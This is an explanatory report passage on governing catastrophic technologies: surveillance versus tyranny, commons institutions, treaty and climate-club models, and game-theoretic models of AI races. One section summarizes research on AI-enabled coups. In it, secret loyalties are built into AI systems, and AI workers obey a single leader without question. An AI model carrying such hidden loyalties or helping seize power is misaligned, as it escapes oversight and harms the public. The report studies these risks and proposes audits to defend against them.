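One reply is that people should invent faster instead of increasing surveillance. A dangerous technology may have an antidote, such as a cheap vaccine against an engineered virus, and faster research would shorten the wait for it. Suppose an antidote arrives ten years after a weapon, and each year there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody uses the weapon. Civilization then has about a 60 per cent chance of surviving until the antidote arrives. If research moves twice as fast, the wait shrinks to five years and the chance rises to about 77 per cent.

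But people have to manufacture and distribute an antidote as well as discover it. If manufacture and distribution take five of the ten years and cannot be hurried, doubling the speed of research shortens the gap only to seven and a half years, and the chance rises to 68 per cent. The antidote also has to be everywhere, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. Faster research doesn't help against a weapon that has no antidote, and Bostrom thinks nuclear weapons may be an example.

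Another objection is that a world government might not use its power to prevent catastrophes. Many governments subsidize fossil fuels instead of taxing them, because the subsidies please powerful groups. A world government would also face lobbying, and it would want dangerous weapons to keep itself in power. Bostrom himself suggests that it might keep a nuclear arsenal. This is a good reason to doubt that more power would bring more safety, but it doesn't show that a world state would be more dangerous than the present world, where governments have the same faults and also arm against each other.

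### A friendlier world, or friendlier surveillance

Nielsen contrasts the hypothesis with a "friendly world hypothesis" that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even without stronger policing or global governance. He treats the two as ends of a scale. He thinks most people who work on advanced technology assume a friendly world without arguing for it, as he did for most of his life.

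To show how a danger could stay hidden, Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand, each grain protected by a thin coating. Its inhabitants might never have seen a fire, since carbon dioxide puts out most fires. But magnesium burns in carbon dioxide, so once they knew enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, they could set the whole surface alight. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but the example weakens the argument that any easy disaster would already have happened by chance, because people who understand a substance can deliberately search for dangerous arrangements of it. The example does not show how likely such a danger is on Earth. Nielsen says nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all the technologies that might ever exist.

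Nielsen is wary of the freedom tag but asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. By "provable" he means very strong safeguards, not a mathematical proof. He is encouraged that companies like Apple seem to have done relatively little harm to individuals, even though Apple knows more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens. However, Apple cannot arrest anyone, and its customers can buy another phone. Nielsen thinks outside oversight, decentralization and competition could prevent many abuses, but he also says surveillance is naturally a monopoly, and he leaves the design for later work.

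### Mapping the dangers and making enemies

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that the urn makes invention look more random than it is. He proposes mapping possible technologies and their connections so that people can find the black balls in advance and leave them in the urn. He compares this to a good mechanic, who can tell where a car is likely to fail without knowing every part. But the map would be just as useful to people looking for a black ball. Its makers would face Szilard's dilemma, because explaining the dangers more clearly would help more people create them.

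Ćirković also proposes opposing totalitarianism to reduce the number of people who want destruction. He suggests that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant share of this "apocalyptic residual". In Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, for example, the astrophysicist Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade. If Ćirković is right, surveillance meant to stop such people could create more of them, which would seem to justify more surveillance.

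The mechanism is plausible, but a novel cannot show how common it is. By Bostrom's reasoning about orders of magnitude, doubling the number of would-be destroyers would raise the risk only about as much as halving their number would lower it. Surveillance that radicalized people could therefore make the world safer if it caught nearly all would-be destroyers, but it might not if it missed most of them. Ćirković accepts that in an unlucky enough world something like the freedom tag might be necessary.

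### Why a world tyranny might last

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote the chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" for a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks. On Econlib (2008), he warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for a world government. He wrote that countries that unite against threats to humanity should consider that "unification itself is the greater threat".

Econlib's *What the Future Holds* explains why earlier totalitarian regimes were brief. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years before it lost a war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives after Mao's death. Caplan concludes that such a regime lasts only if it can produce successors who still believe in it. While freer countries exist, the regime has to let future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously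 behind, and what those leaders learn weakens their belief. A totalitarian world state would not face foreign armies or comparison with freer countries.

Under a world government, ordinary people would also lose "foot voting", the freedom to leave for a better-run country, according to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. This would be a loss even if the government were merely bad.

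Caplan's argument explains how a world tyranny could last, but it is weaker on how likely a world government is to become one. A world government could also be a federation with courts and elections, and Caplan generalizes from only three regimes. He guessed that there is a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, puts the risk much lower, arguing that most long-lasting tyrannies wouldn't be truly perpetual. But Caplan's figure doesn't require the tyranny to last forever, so the two estimates may partly be of different things.

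Advanced AI might let a regime last even if it hasn't conquered the world. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) list what has made past institutions unstable, including foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, and changes in technology or society that favour new values. Like Assadi, they argue that AI systems could preserve an institution's goals, which would remove Caplan's succession problem. They add that the systems could carry out those goals and prevent disruption. They discuss separately whether this is likely. A rival with equally good AI could still threaten the regime.

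AI might also help a small group take power in the first place. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* that AI workers could replace them and obey one leader without question. Somebody could also build secret loyalties into AI systems that others rely on, or a few officials could keep the best systems for planning, persuasion and cyberattack to themselves. The paper's summary names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects as the most likely plotters, even in established democracies. These scenarios are hypothetical, but they are directly relevant to the freedom tag, because AI would do most of the monitoring and fewer people would be in a position to object.

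Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, sharing access among several parties, and having governments buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. Such rules would make a coup harder, but power might also concentrate without one. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores the possibility that human-level AI concentrates the world economy so radically that democratic institutions break down. He considers this unlikely but serious.

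The same technology can aid both cooperation and authoritarian control. 80,000 Hours gives the example of better lie detection, which might help rivals prove that they are keeping an agreement but might also help a regime remove every official who doesn't truly believe in it.

### A break-even sum

Suppose that without stronger control there is a 10 per cent chance of devastation and a 1 per cent chance of permanent tyranny. Control lowers the first to 4 per cent and raises the second to 5 per cent. If *D* is the badness of devastation and *T* the badness of permanent tyranny, control pays only if

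0.06 × *D* > 0.04 × *T*, or *T* < 1.5 × *D*

It is worth having, in other words, only if tyranny is less than 1.5 times as bad as devastation. Changing the invented probabilities changes the answer a great deal:

| Chance of devastation | Chance of permanent tyranny | Control pays if tyranny is |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 10% to 4% | Rises from 1% to 5% | Less than 1.5 times as bad |
| Falls from 10% to 4% | Rises from 1% to 2% | Less than 6 times as bad |
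| Falls from 10% to 8% | Rises from 1% to 5% | Less than half as bad |
| Falls from 10% to 9% | Rises from 1% to 1.1% | Less than 10 times as bad |

The sum also leaves out the ordinary burden of living under control, counting only the risk of tyranny. If that burden were 2 per cent as bad as devastation, the limit in the first row would fall from 1.5 to 1.

Nobody knows the real values to use in this calculation. The chance of devastation depends on technologies that nobody has invented, and how much control would reduce it depends on how well a system that has never existed would work. Caplan's 5 per cent is a guess at the overall chance of tyranny, but the calculation requires the change in that chance caused by a particular policy. Bostrom argues that a careful system built in calm times might even lower the risk of tyranny, by forestalling a worse one built in a panic. In that case control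 would be worthwhile however bad tyranny was, as long as it also reduced the chance of devastation and its ordinary burden was small enough.

People also disagree about how bad the two outcomes are. Humanity might recover from losing 15 per cent of its population but would never recover from a permanent tyranny, which could therefore be far more than 1.5 times as bad. If devastation meant extinction, the two might be much closer to equally bad, though 80,000 Hours thinks a perpetual dystopia could be worse than extinction.

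The last row of the table could describe a narrow measure, such as checking who orders dangerous DNA. Such a measure removes much less risk than the freedom tag is meant to, but it passes a stricter test because it increases the risk of tyranny so little.

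## Arguments for incentives, self-governing institutions and defence

Calls for a world authority usually assume that rivals who share a danger cannot restrain themselves. The ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) gave the best-known argument for this assumption in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, where he imagined herders who share a pasture. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the profit from it, while everyone shares the damage from overgrazing. Each herder therefore keeps adding animals until nothing is left to graze.

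Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon". He meant laws against bank robbery, but also parking meters, which are incentives in the sense used here because they make a long stay expensive without forbidding it. Assadi reads Hardin as saying that the pasture can be saved only if the state manages it or divides it into private plots and enforces the boundaries.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the commons*, replied that both remedies assume an authority that knows enough to get them right. In her example, two herders each earn 10 if both limit their animals and nothing if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1. A government agency fines overgrazers 2, which deters them if it never makes a mistake. But if it judges correctly only 70 per cent of the time, it also fines herders who limit their animals 30 per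 cent of the time. When one herder limits their animals, the other now earns 9.4 on average by doing the same and 9.6 by overgrazing. Both therefore overgraze and lose 1.4 each to fines on average, which leaves them worse off than with no agency.

With a fine of 2, the agency has to be right more than 75 per cent of the time to restore restraint. A fine of 3 would restore it even at 70 per cent, but each honest herder would then lose 0.9 on average to mistaken fines.

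Ostrom also describes how Nepal nationalized its village forests to protect them. Villagers felt they had lost control of the forests and began to strip them. The government reversed the policy in 1978 and started returning forest land to the villages, with encouraging results for replanting.

### The fishery at Alanya

Alanya, the Turkish fishery that Assadi cites, is Ostrom's opening example of people solving such a problem themselves. About 100 fishers worked there, mostly in boats with a crew of two or three. By the early 1970s they were fighting over the best spots, sometimes violently, and wasting money racing each other to them. Members of the local cooperative spent more than a decade working out a better system by trial and error:

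1. Each September the fishers list everyone eligible, which means every licensed fisher, whether or not they belong to the cooperative.
2. They list the named fishing sites, spaced so that a net at one site doesn't block the fish from the next.
3. They draw lots for starting sites.
4. From September to January each boat moves one site east every day. From January to May it moves one site west. The fish migrate along the coast and back, so this gives everyone an equal chance at the best sites.
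5. Every fisher endorses the list, and they deposit it with the mayor and the local police.

In 1983 there were 37 boats for 34 sites, according to SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery* (2025). Fishers who drew no site mended nets or fished with longlines until their turn in the rotation.

Enforcement takes almost no effort. A fisher whose turn it is at a good site will be there early in the morning, so he will meet anyone who tries to take it, and the others will back him because they want the same protection when they have a good site. Ostrom reports that the fishers settled the few violations easily at the coffeehouse. But she also says they were ready to defend their sites physically, and SES Library records social sanctions and occasional threats of violence. The state also helped to make the system legitimate. The agreement wasn't legally binding, but a national law gave cooperatives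 authority over "local arrangements".

Ostrom herself rated Alanya "fragile" because nothing limited how many people could join the fishery. SES Library's contributors looked for later information on the case and found none, so it is unclear whether the system lasted.

### What the lasting institutions had in common

Her stronger cases include Swiss and Japanese mountain commons and Spanish irrigation systems, some of them centuries old. She drew eight design principles from them:

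1. It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions.
3. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties are graduated, rising with the seriousness of the offence.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside governments accept the users' right to organize.
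8. Larger systems work in layers, with small groups inside bigger ones.

The penalties range from trivial fines to banishment. Ostrom thinks a small first fine often works better than a large one. Most offenders, she says, usually comply and have given in to temptation once, and a heavy fine might make them resentful. The fine also reassures everyone else that cheats get caught. In the Spanish systems the guards keep part of the fines, which gives them a reason to look for violations, and the farmers can dismiss a guard who doesn't.

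So these communities do use coercion. Ostrom borrows the term "quasi-voluntary compliance" from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who used it to describe taxpayers. Most people pay willingly, but only while they believe that others are paying and that the state will force those who don't. In Ostrom's villages, the guards answer to the people they watch, which keeps the coercion from becoming authoritarian.

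None of the failed institutions in her book met more than three of the principles. The lasting ones met all that applied to them, but that proves little because she derived the principles from those cases. She called the list speculative. The failures are a better test, but there are only a handful of them.

It is doubtful how far any of this applies to states and large firms. Ostrom limited her study to groups of 50 to 15,000 people, each within one country and heavily dependent on a renewable resource. She also left out cases where users could seriously harm outsiders, as users of a dangerous technology could. Graduated penalties are also harder to defend for such a technology, because a small fine for a first offence makes sense when the group loses a day's fish, but not when the offence could start a pandemic.

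Firms within one country come closer to Ostrom's conditions than states do. There may be only a few of them, and where the law allows them to cooperate, they can sign contracts that courts will enforce. But competition law sometimes forbids cooperation, and then firms may not even be able to negotiate openly. Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) warns against extrapolating from Ostrom's cases to states, because a government could at least potentially have stepped in at Alanya.

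### Why large treaties tend to achieve little

Barrett's theory explains why the number of countries that can sustain full cooperation varies so much between problems. Suppose that cutting pollution costs a country 100 and that each country's cut is worth 50 to every country, including itself. If all 200 countries cut, each gains 200 × 50 − 100 = 9,900. But a country that leaves the treaty saves 100 and loses only the 50 from its own cut, so it gains by leaving unless the others punish it.

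Within the treaty, the remaining 199 can punish the deserter only by stopping their own cuts. If they stop, each gets nothing. If they carry on without the deserter, each gets 199 × 50 − 100 = 9,850. They will therefore carry on, and since everyone can foresee this, the threat to stop deters nobody.

A treaty with three members can hold. If one leaves and the other two continue, each of the two gets 2 × 50 − 100 = 0, which is no better than giving up. Their threat to give up if one leaves is therefore believable, and the third country stays in to keep its gain of 50.

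In general, if a cut costs a country *c* and is worth *b* to every country, full cooperation can hold among at most 1 + *c*/*b* countries. For all 200 countries to cooperate when a cut costs 100, *b* can be no more than about 0.5. Each country's net gain is then only about half a unit. A worldwide treaty can therefore hold only when countries gain very little from it.

Barrett also asked whether it would help if states always kept their promises, as the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes believed they generally do. In this version of the model, it would not. A country that cheats does no more harm than one that leaves, so any threat strong enough to keep members in will also stop them from cheating. The difficulty is free riding, which means enjoying an agreement's benefits without contributing to it.

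VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* sums up the predicted treaties as "broad but shallow, or deep but narrow". FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* describes a successful narrow one, the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty, which had four members. Barrett's model treats all countries as identical and gives little insight into partial cooperation, so the formula is a guide to what matters but can't predict the membership of a real treaty. It also leaves out penalties from outside the problem itself, such as the ozone treaty's restrictions on trade with non-members, which the Kyoto Protocol lacked.

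### Climate clubs

In *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) proposes a treaty based on a penalty of that kind. Members agree on a minimum price for emitting a ton of carbon dioxide, which each can impose through a tax or a trading scheme. They make no payments to one another, and they all put the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members.

He tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff in a model of 15 world regions. Without a tariff, no region joined. When he started the model with the original Kyoto members and no penalties, the agreement always collapsed.

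| Carbon price per ton | Cut in emissions if every region joins | What tariffs achieve |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | Every region joins at a tariff of about 2% or more |
| $25 | 18% | Every region joins at a tariff of about 2% or more |
| $50 | 36% | A tariff of 5% or more brings over 90% of the possible gains |
| $100 | 72% | Even a 10% tariff doesn't bring every region in |

Suppose the price is $25 and the other rich countries have joined. Without a tariff, joining would cost the United States a net $8.2 billion a year. With a 4 per cent tariff, joining would bring it a net gain of $44.1 billion. It would avoid $15.6 billion in trade losses from staying out and gain $36.7 billion because it could tax imports from countries still outside. The $36.7 billion gain would disappear once everyone had joined, but avoiding the $15.6 billion loss would still outweigh the $8.2 billion cost of joining.

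Barrett's limit doesn't apply to the club because, in Nordhaus's model, punishing non-members with a small tariff benefits the country that imposes it. This depends on his assumption that the treaty changes trade law so that non-members cannot retaliate. Retaliation would make the punishment costly for members and the threat less believable. Nordhaus presents the club as an idealized example and warns that tying climate policy to trade could endanger an open trading system that took decades to build.

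Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, tested climate clubs, which promise to lift trade penalties on countries that join, in a model that includes global supply chains. A club achieved 33 to 68 per cent of what an ideal worldwide carbon price would. Carbon taxes at the border achieved only 3.4 per cent, largely because they came without that promise.

The failure at a $100 carbon price is a bad sign for using incentives to steer dangerous technology. The cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price, while the tariff hurts non-members no more than before. Most regions would therefore rather pay the tariff than join, and with few members, the tariff applies in few markets. A state that expects its survival to depend on a technology would give up far more by accepting limits on it than a region would by accepting a $100 carbon price.

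### Hidden information and broken promises

Two rivals may fail to reach a deal that would benefit both. Suppose they dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by going to war. If both believe the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning, it expects 50 from a war and the second expects 30. Any settlement that gives the first between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting. But if the second wrongly believes its own chance is 70 per cent, it expects 60 from a war. Together they now demand at least 110, so no division of the 100 can satisfy both.

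Sharing information may not solve this problem, because each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and proving its claims may reveal information an enemy could use. Assadi gives the example of the United States trying to show that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike. The evidence might help an enemy find and destroy them.

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A state might one day use one to prove a claim about its forces while keeping their details secret. But the proof would show only that the data meet some condition, so somebody would still have to check that the data describe real weapons. A leader's resolve is even harder to prove, and there are no reliable lie detectors to help.

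A deal can fail even when both sides have full information if they cannot commit to it, because a country that gains from a settlement may use its new strength to demand more. The deposits that Assadi mentions are one way to address this. In the two-player game at the start of this report, a deposit of 2.5 that a party loses if it races would have the same effect as a fine of 2.5. But the parties would have to agree to pay it, someone would have to hold the money beyond the reach of both, and inspectors would have to establish who had raced. Automated escrow services based on cryptography already exist, though Assadi notes that their main users so far have been criminals such as ransomware gangs. A deposit also would not deter a party if winning the race would make it so powerful that it no longer cared about the money.

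A more speculative idea is the "treaty bot", a robot that rivals build together to enforce their agreement. The rivals would not need to trust each other's future governments, but they would still need to trust each other's engineers. The disarmament software contest described earlier is a reason to be cautious about trusting the engineers.

### Voluntary cooperation among many powers

*Gaming the Future* (2022), by Mark S. Miller, Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann, extends this hope for better bargaining tools to civilization as a whole. It describes civilization as a repeated game among people, institutions and eventually AI systems. The players don't have to agree on a final goal, as long as the rules let them find arrangements that each prefers to having no deal. The game then tends to leave them better off.

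Much of the book is about the technology this would require. Smart contracts, programs that carry out agreements automatically, could let strangers make deals without relying on the same court. Computer systems could give each program access only to what it needs for its task, which would limit the damage from a faulty or malicious one. For physical dangers such as engineered diseases, the book proposes that many independent powers watch and check one another, because a single world authority strong enough to do the job would itself be very dangerous.

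The main difficulty is that a voluntary deal can harm people outside it. A laboratory and its customer may both be happy to trade in a dangerous virus, but the people it could infect have no part in the contract. Mutual monitoring is supposed to deal with such cases, but somebody then has to stop the laboratory, and that part of the programme isn't voluntary. Monitoring would also require a great deal of inspection, though the inspectors would not all work for the same ruler.

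### Favouring defence

Buterin's defensive programme, d/acc, aims to reduce the need for monitoring and punishment. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defensive, decentralized or democratic, among other things. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued that people should speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, especially those that don't put one group in charge of everyone's protection. His examples include cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines against pandemics, software mathematically proven free of certain faults, and tools that let people who usually disagree check a claim together. He pointed to Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer and helped its local self-government survive.

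Markets undersupply such protection, as Nielsen observed, because many of those who benefit don't pay. Buterin supports quadratic funding as one remedy. A central fund tops up donations so that a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of the individual donations. If one person gives $100, the project gets $100. If 100 people give $1 each, it gets $10,000. The formula rewards projects that many people value, but someone has to supply the central fund, and a cheat can profit by posing as many donors.

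Some attacks may have no good defence. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin accepted that defensive technology might not be ready in time if very powerful AI arrived soon. He suggested legal liability for those who use, deploy or develop AI. If that was not enough, he suggested that governments require industrial-scale AI chips to stop working unless several international bodies authorized them every week. In an emergency, those bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Each authorization would cover all the chips or none, so the bodies could not use it to favour one company or country.

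The chip switch shows that even a programme built on decentralization may need coercion, since chip owners could not refuse it. Dividing the keys among several bodies and making the switch all-or-nothing would reduce the risk of authoritarian control, but those bodies could still threaten to turn off much of the world's AI.

### A share in the winner

Incentives might also work by giving rivals a stake in each other's success. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom considers letting private ventures develop artificial general intelligence while people, companies and governments worldwide buy shares in them. The ventures would operate under their host country's law, with stronger safety rules and firmer guarantees that the country would respect foreign investors' rights. He compares this with a secret national project like the Manhattan Project and an international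 laboratory like CERN. The main practical advantage of the investment model is that company law and stock markets already exist, so governments would have less to invent quickly.

Owning shares in the leader could weaken a rival's incentive to race. Suppose that leading in AI is worth 100, and that a rival can spend 10 for a 30 per cent chance of overtaking the leader. Racing then gains the rival 20 on average. If it already owns a quarter of the leader, overtaking destroys shares worth 25, so racing gains the rival only 0.3 × 75 − 10 = 12.5. Racing would stop being profitable if the rival owned about two-thirds of the leader. If racing also carried a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that made everything worthless, owning about 46 per cent would be enough.

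These are very large stakes, and at most two rivals could each own 46 per cent of the same company. Smaller holdings would make a race less attractive without ending it. They would also do little to dissuade a government that wants AI for military power, because owning shares would not give it that power. The shares are worth something only if the host country honours them, and it would be most tempted to seize the company when the company became most valuable. People too poor to invest would get nothing directly.

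### Who pays, and who gains power

None of these incentives would work on the undeterrable people in Bostrom's argument, though better defences could still work against them. Incentives also require someone who can pay rewards or exclude those who don't cooperate. Paying rivals to hold back is itself a collective action problem, because each country would prefer the others to provide the money. A generous reward for abandoning dangerous projects also gives others a reason to start one. Exclusion works only if the club has something that outsiders badly want. A climate club, for example, would need some large economies as members before its penalties had much effect.

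Whoever controls the payments or the market gains power over those who depend on them. *Design commitments for trustworthy technoprogressive governance* (2026), a post on the blog dw2, warns that powerful actors will resist accountability even when the constraints on them are reasonable. It proposes an exceptionally high burden of proof for any arrangement that would be extremely difficult to challenge, reverse or escape. A small tariff probably passes that test, since countries can repeal it. But a country outside a climate club would have no vote on the tariff it pays, unlike the farmers in Ostrom's irrigation systems, who could dismiss their guards.

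## Mathematical models of technology races

Whether a deposit, a tariff or a share in the leading company can deter a rival from racing depends on what the rival gains by racing, what it fears and what it can observe. The two-player game reduced this to one choice per player and a table of four outcomes. Larger models follow a race over time, so rivals can pull ahead, catch up, hide their progress or change their minds. Researchers can use these models to prove which conditions make restraint stable, but not to establish whether a real race meets those conditions.

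*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of a race to build AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the more safety it gave up, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. In one case, capability and safety both range from 0 to 1, and each team thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. If the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. If two teams instead think a rival's victory would be only half as bad as a disaster, they take no risks.

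In this model, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent when two very hostile teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. The model lets the teams choose only once, so they cannot reward a rival for holding back or punish it for cheating.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that respond to each other continuously. It examines when profit-seeking firms would slow AI development to a safe pace without a government forcing them to.

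Each firm picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm's capability is above the threshold. The hazard rate, which is the chance of a disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet, may rise as that firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it.

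Until then, a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate *α* and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate *β*. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at *α* − *β*. Firms discount future profits at rate *r*.

Suppose the firms start level at the threshold, each earning 1 a year. If both pace at speed *g*, they stay exactly at the threshold. They face no danger, and their profits grow at *g*(*α* − *β*). The value of a growing stream of profit is its starting level divided by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate, so

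value of pacing = 1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

If both race, profits grow faster but may end at any moment. A constant hazard rate *h* has the same effect as extra discounting:

value of racing = 1 / (*r* + *h* − (*α* − *β*))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger, which simplifies to

*h* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

By pacing, the firms avoid the risk of losing everything, on the left-hand side, but give up the profit growth on the right-hand side. With *r* = 0.3, *α* − *β* = 0.2 and *g* = 0.5, the two sides are equal at a hazard of 0.1.

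| Hazard rate | Value if both pace | Value if both race |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 6.67 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 3.33 |

If the hazard grows as the firms get further ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give racing the same value. The condition then has the same form as it does for a constant hazard.

At a hazard of 0.05 a year, racing carries a 39 per cent chance of disaster within ten years, yet both firms prefer it because they count only their own lost profits. If they also counted the harm to everyone else, they would choose pacing at lower hazards. In this range, no agreement between the firms would benefit both, so only an outside reward or penalty could slow them.

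### Preferring restraint and keeping to it

The condition above compares two outcomes that the firms can reach only together, but each firm controls only its own speed. Fudenberg and Koh therefore look for equilibria, which are stable in the same sense as the outcomes of the two-player game, and find two cutoffs.

| Effective hazard | Which behaviour can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
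| From (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to (1 − *g*)*α* | Either |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing, but not racing whatever the rival does |

The lower cutoff equals the break-even point because a firm can always secure at least the value of joint racing by racing, so it will not accept a pact worth less. The upper cutoff concerns a leader whose rival races no matter what the leader does. When both firms slow down, each loses some of its own growth but benefits from its rival's slower progress, so each firm's net loss is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). A leader that slows down alone does not get that benefit and loses (1 − *g*)*α*.

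Pacing is worth 5 and racing 3.33, but what the firms will do also depends on *α* and *β*. If *α* is 0.45 and *β* is 0.25, the upper cutoff is 0.225. A hazard of 0.2 then falls in the middle range, and the firms may race even though both would be better off pacing. If *α* is 0.3 and *β* is 0.1, the upper cutoff is 0.15, and a hazard of 0.2 rules out unconditional racing.

The middle range resembles the trust dilemma, where each side restrains itself only if it expects the other to. Both firms can sustain a pact by pacing until either one breaks it, then racing permanently. The threat to race is believable because racing is itself an equilibrium, so the pact is self-enforcing, but the mathematics gives the firms no reason to expect pacing rather than racing.

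They also have to start in time. Suppose two level firms are already above the threshold and the hazard is 0.2. With the same *r*, *g* and *α* − *β*, they prefer to pause only if safety will catch up within about 1.6 years. If it would take longer, they prefer to keep racing, because during a pause they would still face the hazard but would not grow.

Faster safety research makes restraint more attractive. At a hazard of 0.05, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the value of pacing from 5 to 7.14, which exceeds the 6.67 from racing. In the model, firms can't control *g*, but in practice a government or donor could give them an incentive for restraint, without penalizing anyone, by funding more safety research.

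### What rivals can see

In another version of the model, a firm deploys new capabilities after a fixed lag, and its rival cannot see or respond to them until then. A firm that breaks the pact can therefore race unnoticed during the lag and build a lead of (1 − *g*) times the length of the lag. When the rival finds out, it races too, but it can no longer close the gap.

With *α* = 0.45, *β* = 0.25 and a hazard of 0.2, the pact survives any lag up to about 6.9 years. At a hazard of 0.11, just above the lower cutoff, it survives only lags up to about five months. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag. Secrecy is therefore most damaging when firms only slightly prefer pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms commit to revealing their internal progress, for example by letting outside evaluators such as METR, which tests advanced AI models, follow it from inside.

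An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can stop racing but never restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, then in every equilibrium the race ends no later than the point where the danger of continuing outweighs the gain in profit. If firms find out slowly enough, racing until disaster can also be an equilibrium.

A firm in this model may also suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. When trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria, and faster detection can at first make things worse. A firm that will quickly learn that its rival has stopped can wait for the rival to go first, and the rival can reason the same way. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

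These results seem to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous, but their model gives each team only a single choice. Learning that a rival is close can then only change how much safety a team gives up. When a race continues, information can also expose a cheat in time for the other side to respond.

### The prize and the shared danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan asks how much faster competing companies develop AI than they would under a common rule, and why. Gan models three labs during a "takeoff period" that runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Using more gets the lab to the end of the period sooner but leaves less time for safety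 research before the most dangerous stages. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake.

The labs move faster than they would under a common rule for two reasons. First, they are competing for a commercial prize. A lab that speeds up improves its chance of winning at the others' expense, but if all three speed up equally, nobody's chances improve. Second, a lab's extra speed endangers all three labs' stakes, but the lab considers only the risk to its own.

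Gan measures the two forces by how much danger a month's delay must remove before a lab will accept it. Under a common rule, labs that wait lose 0.25 per cent a month, their discount rate. A lab competing for the prize also loses about 2.5 per cent a month through worse odds of winning, for a total of about 2.75 per cent. Because it counts only a third of the danger it removes, it will wait only if the month removes three times that total, or about 8.3 per cent, which is 33 times as much as under the common rule.

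| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 75 per cent in the first row is an assumption of the scenario, not an estimate of the real risk. Gan took it and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI scenarios. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend 50 per cent of their computing power on capability research. Under these assumptions, a common rule would stretch the period from the assumed 18 months to 69.

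Gan also assumes a lower risk of 25 per cent instead of 75 per cent. The common rule then reduces the risk to 3.8 per cent, but the contest matters less. At 75 per cent, removing the contest before correcting labs' undercounting of the danger closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, while removing it afterwards closes 39 per cent. At 25 per cent, the figures are 69 and 20 per cent. The order matters because the contest and the undercounting multiply each other. When a lab counts only a third of the danger, every private reason for speed, including the prize, weighs three times as much against that danger.

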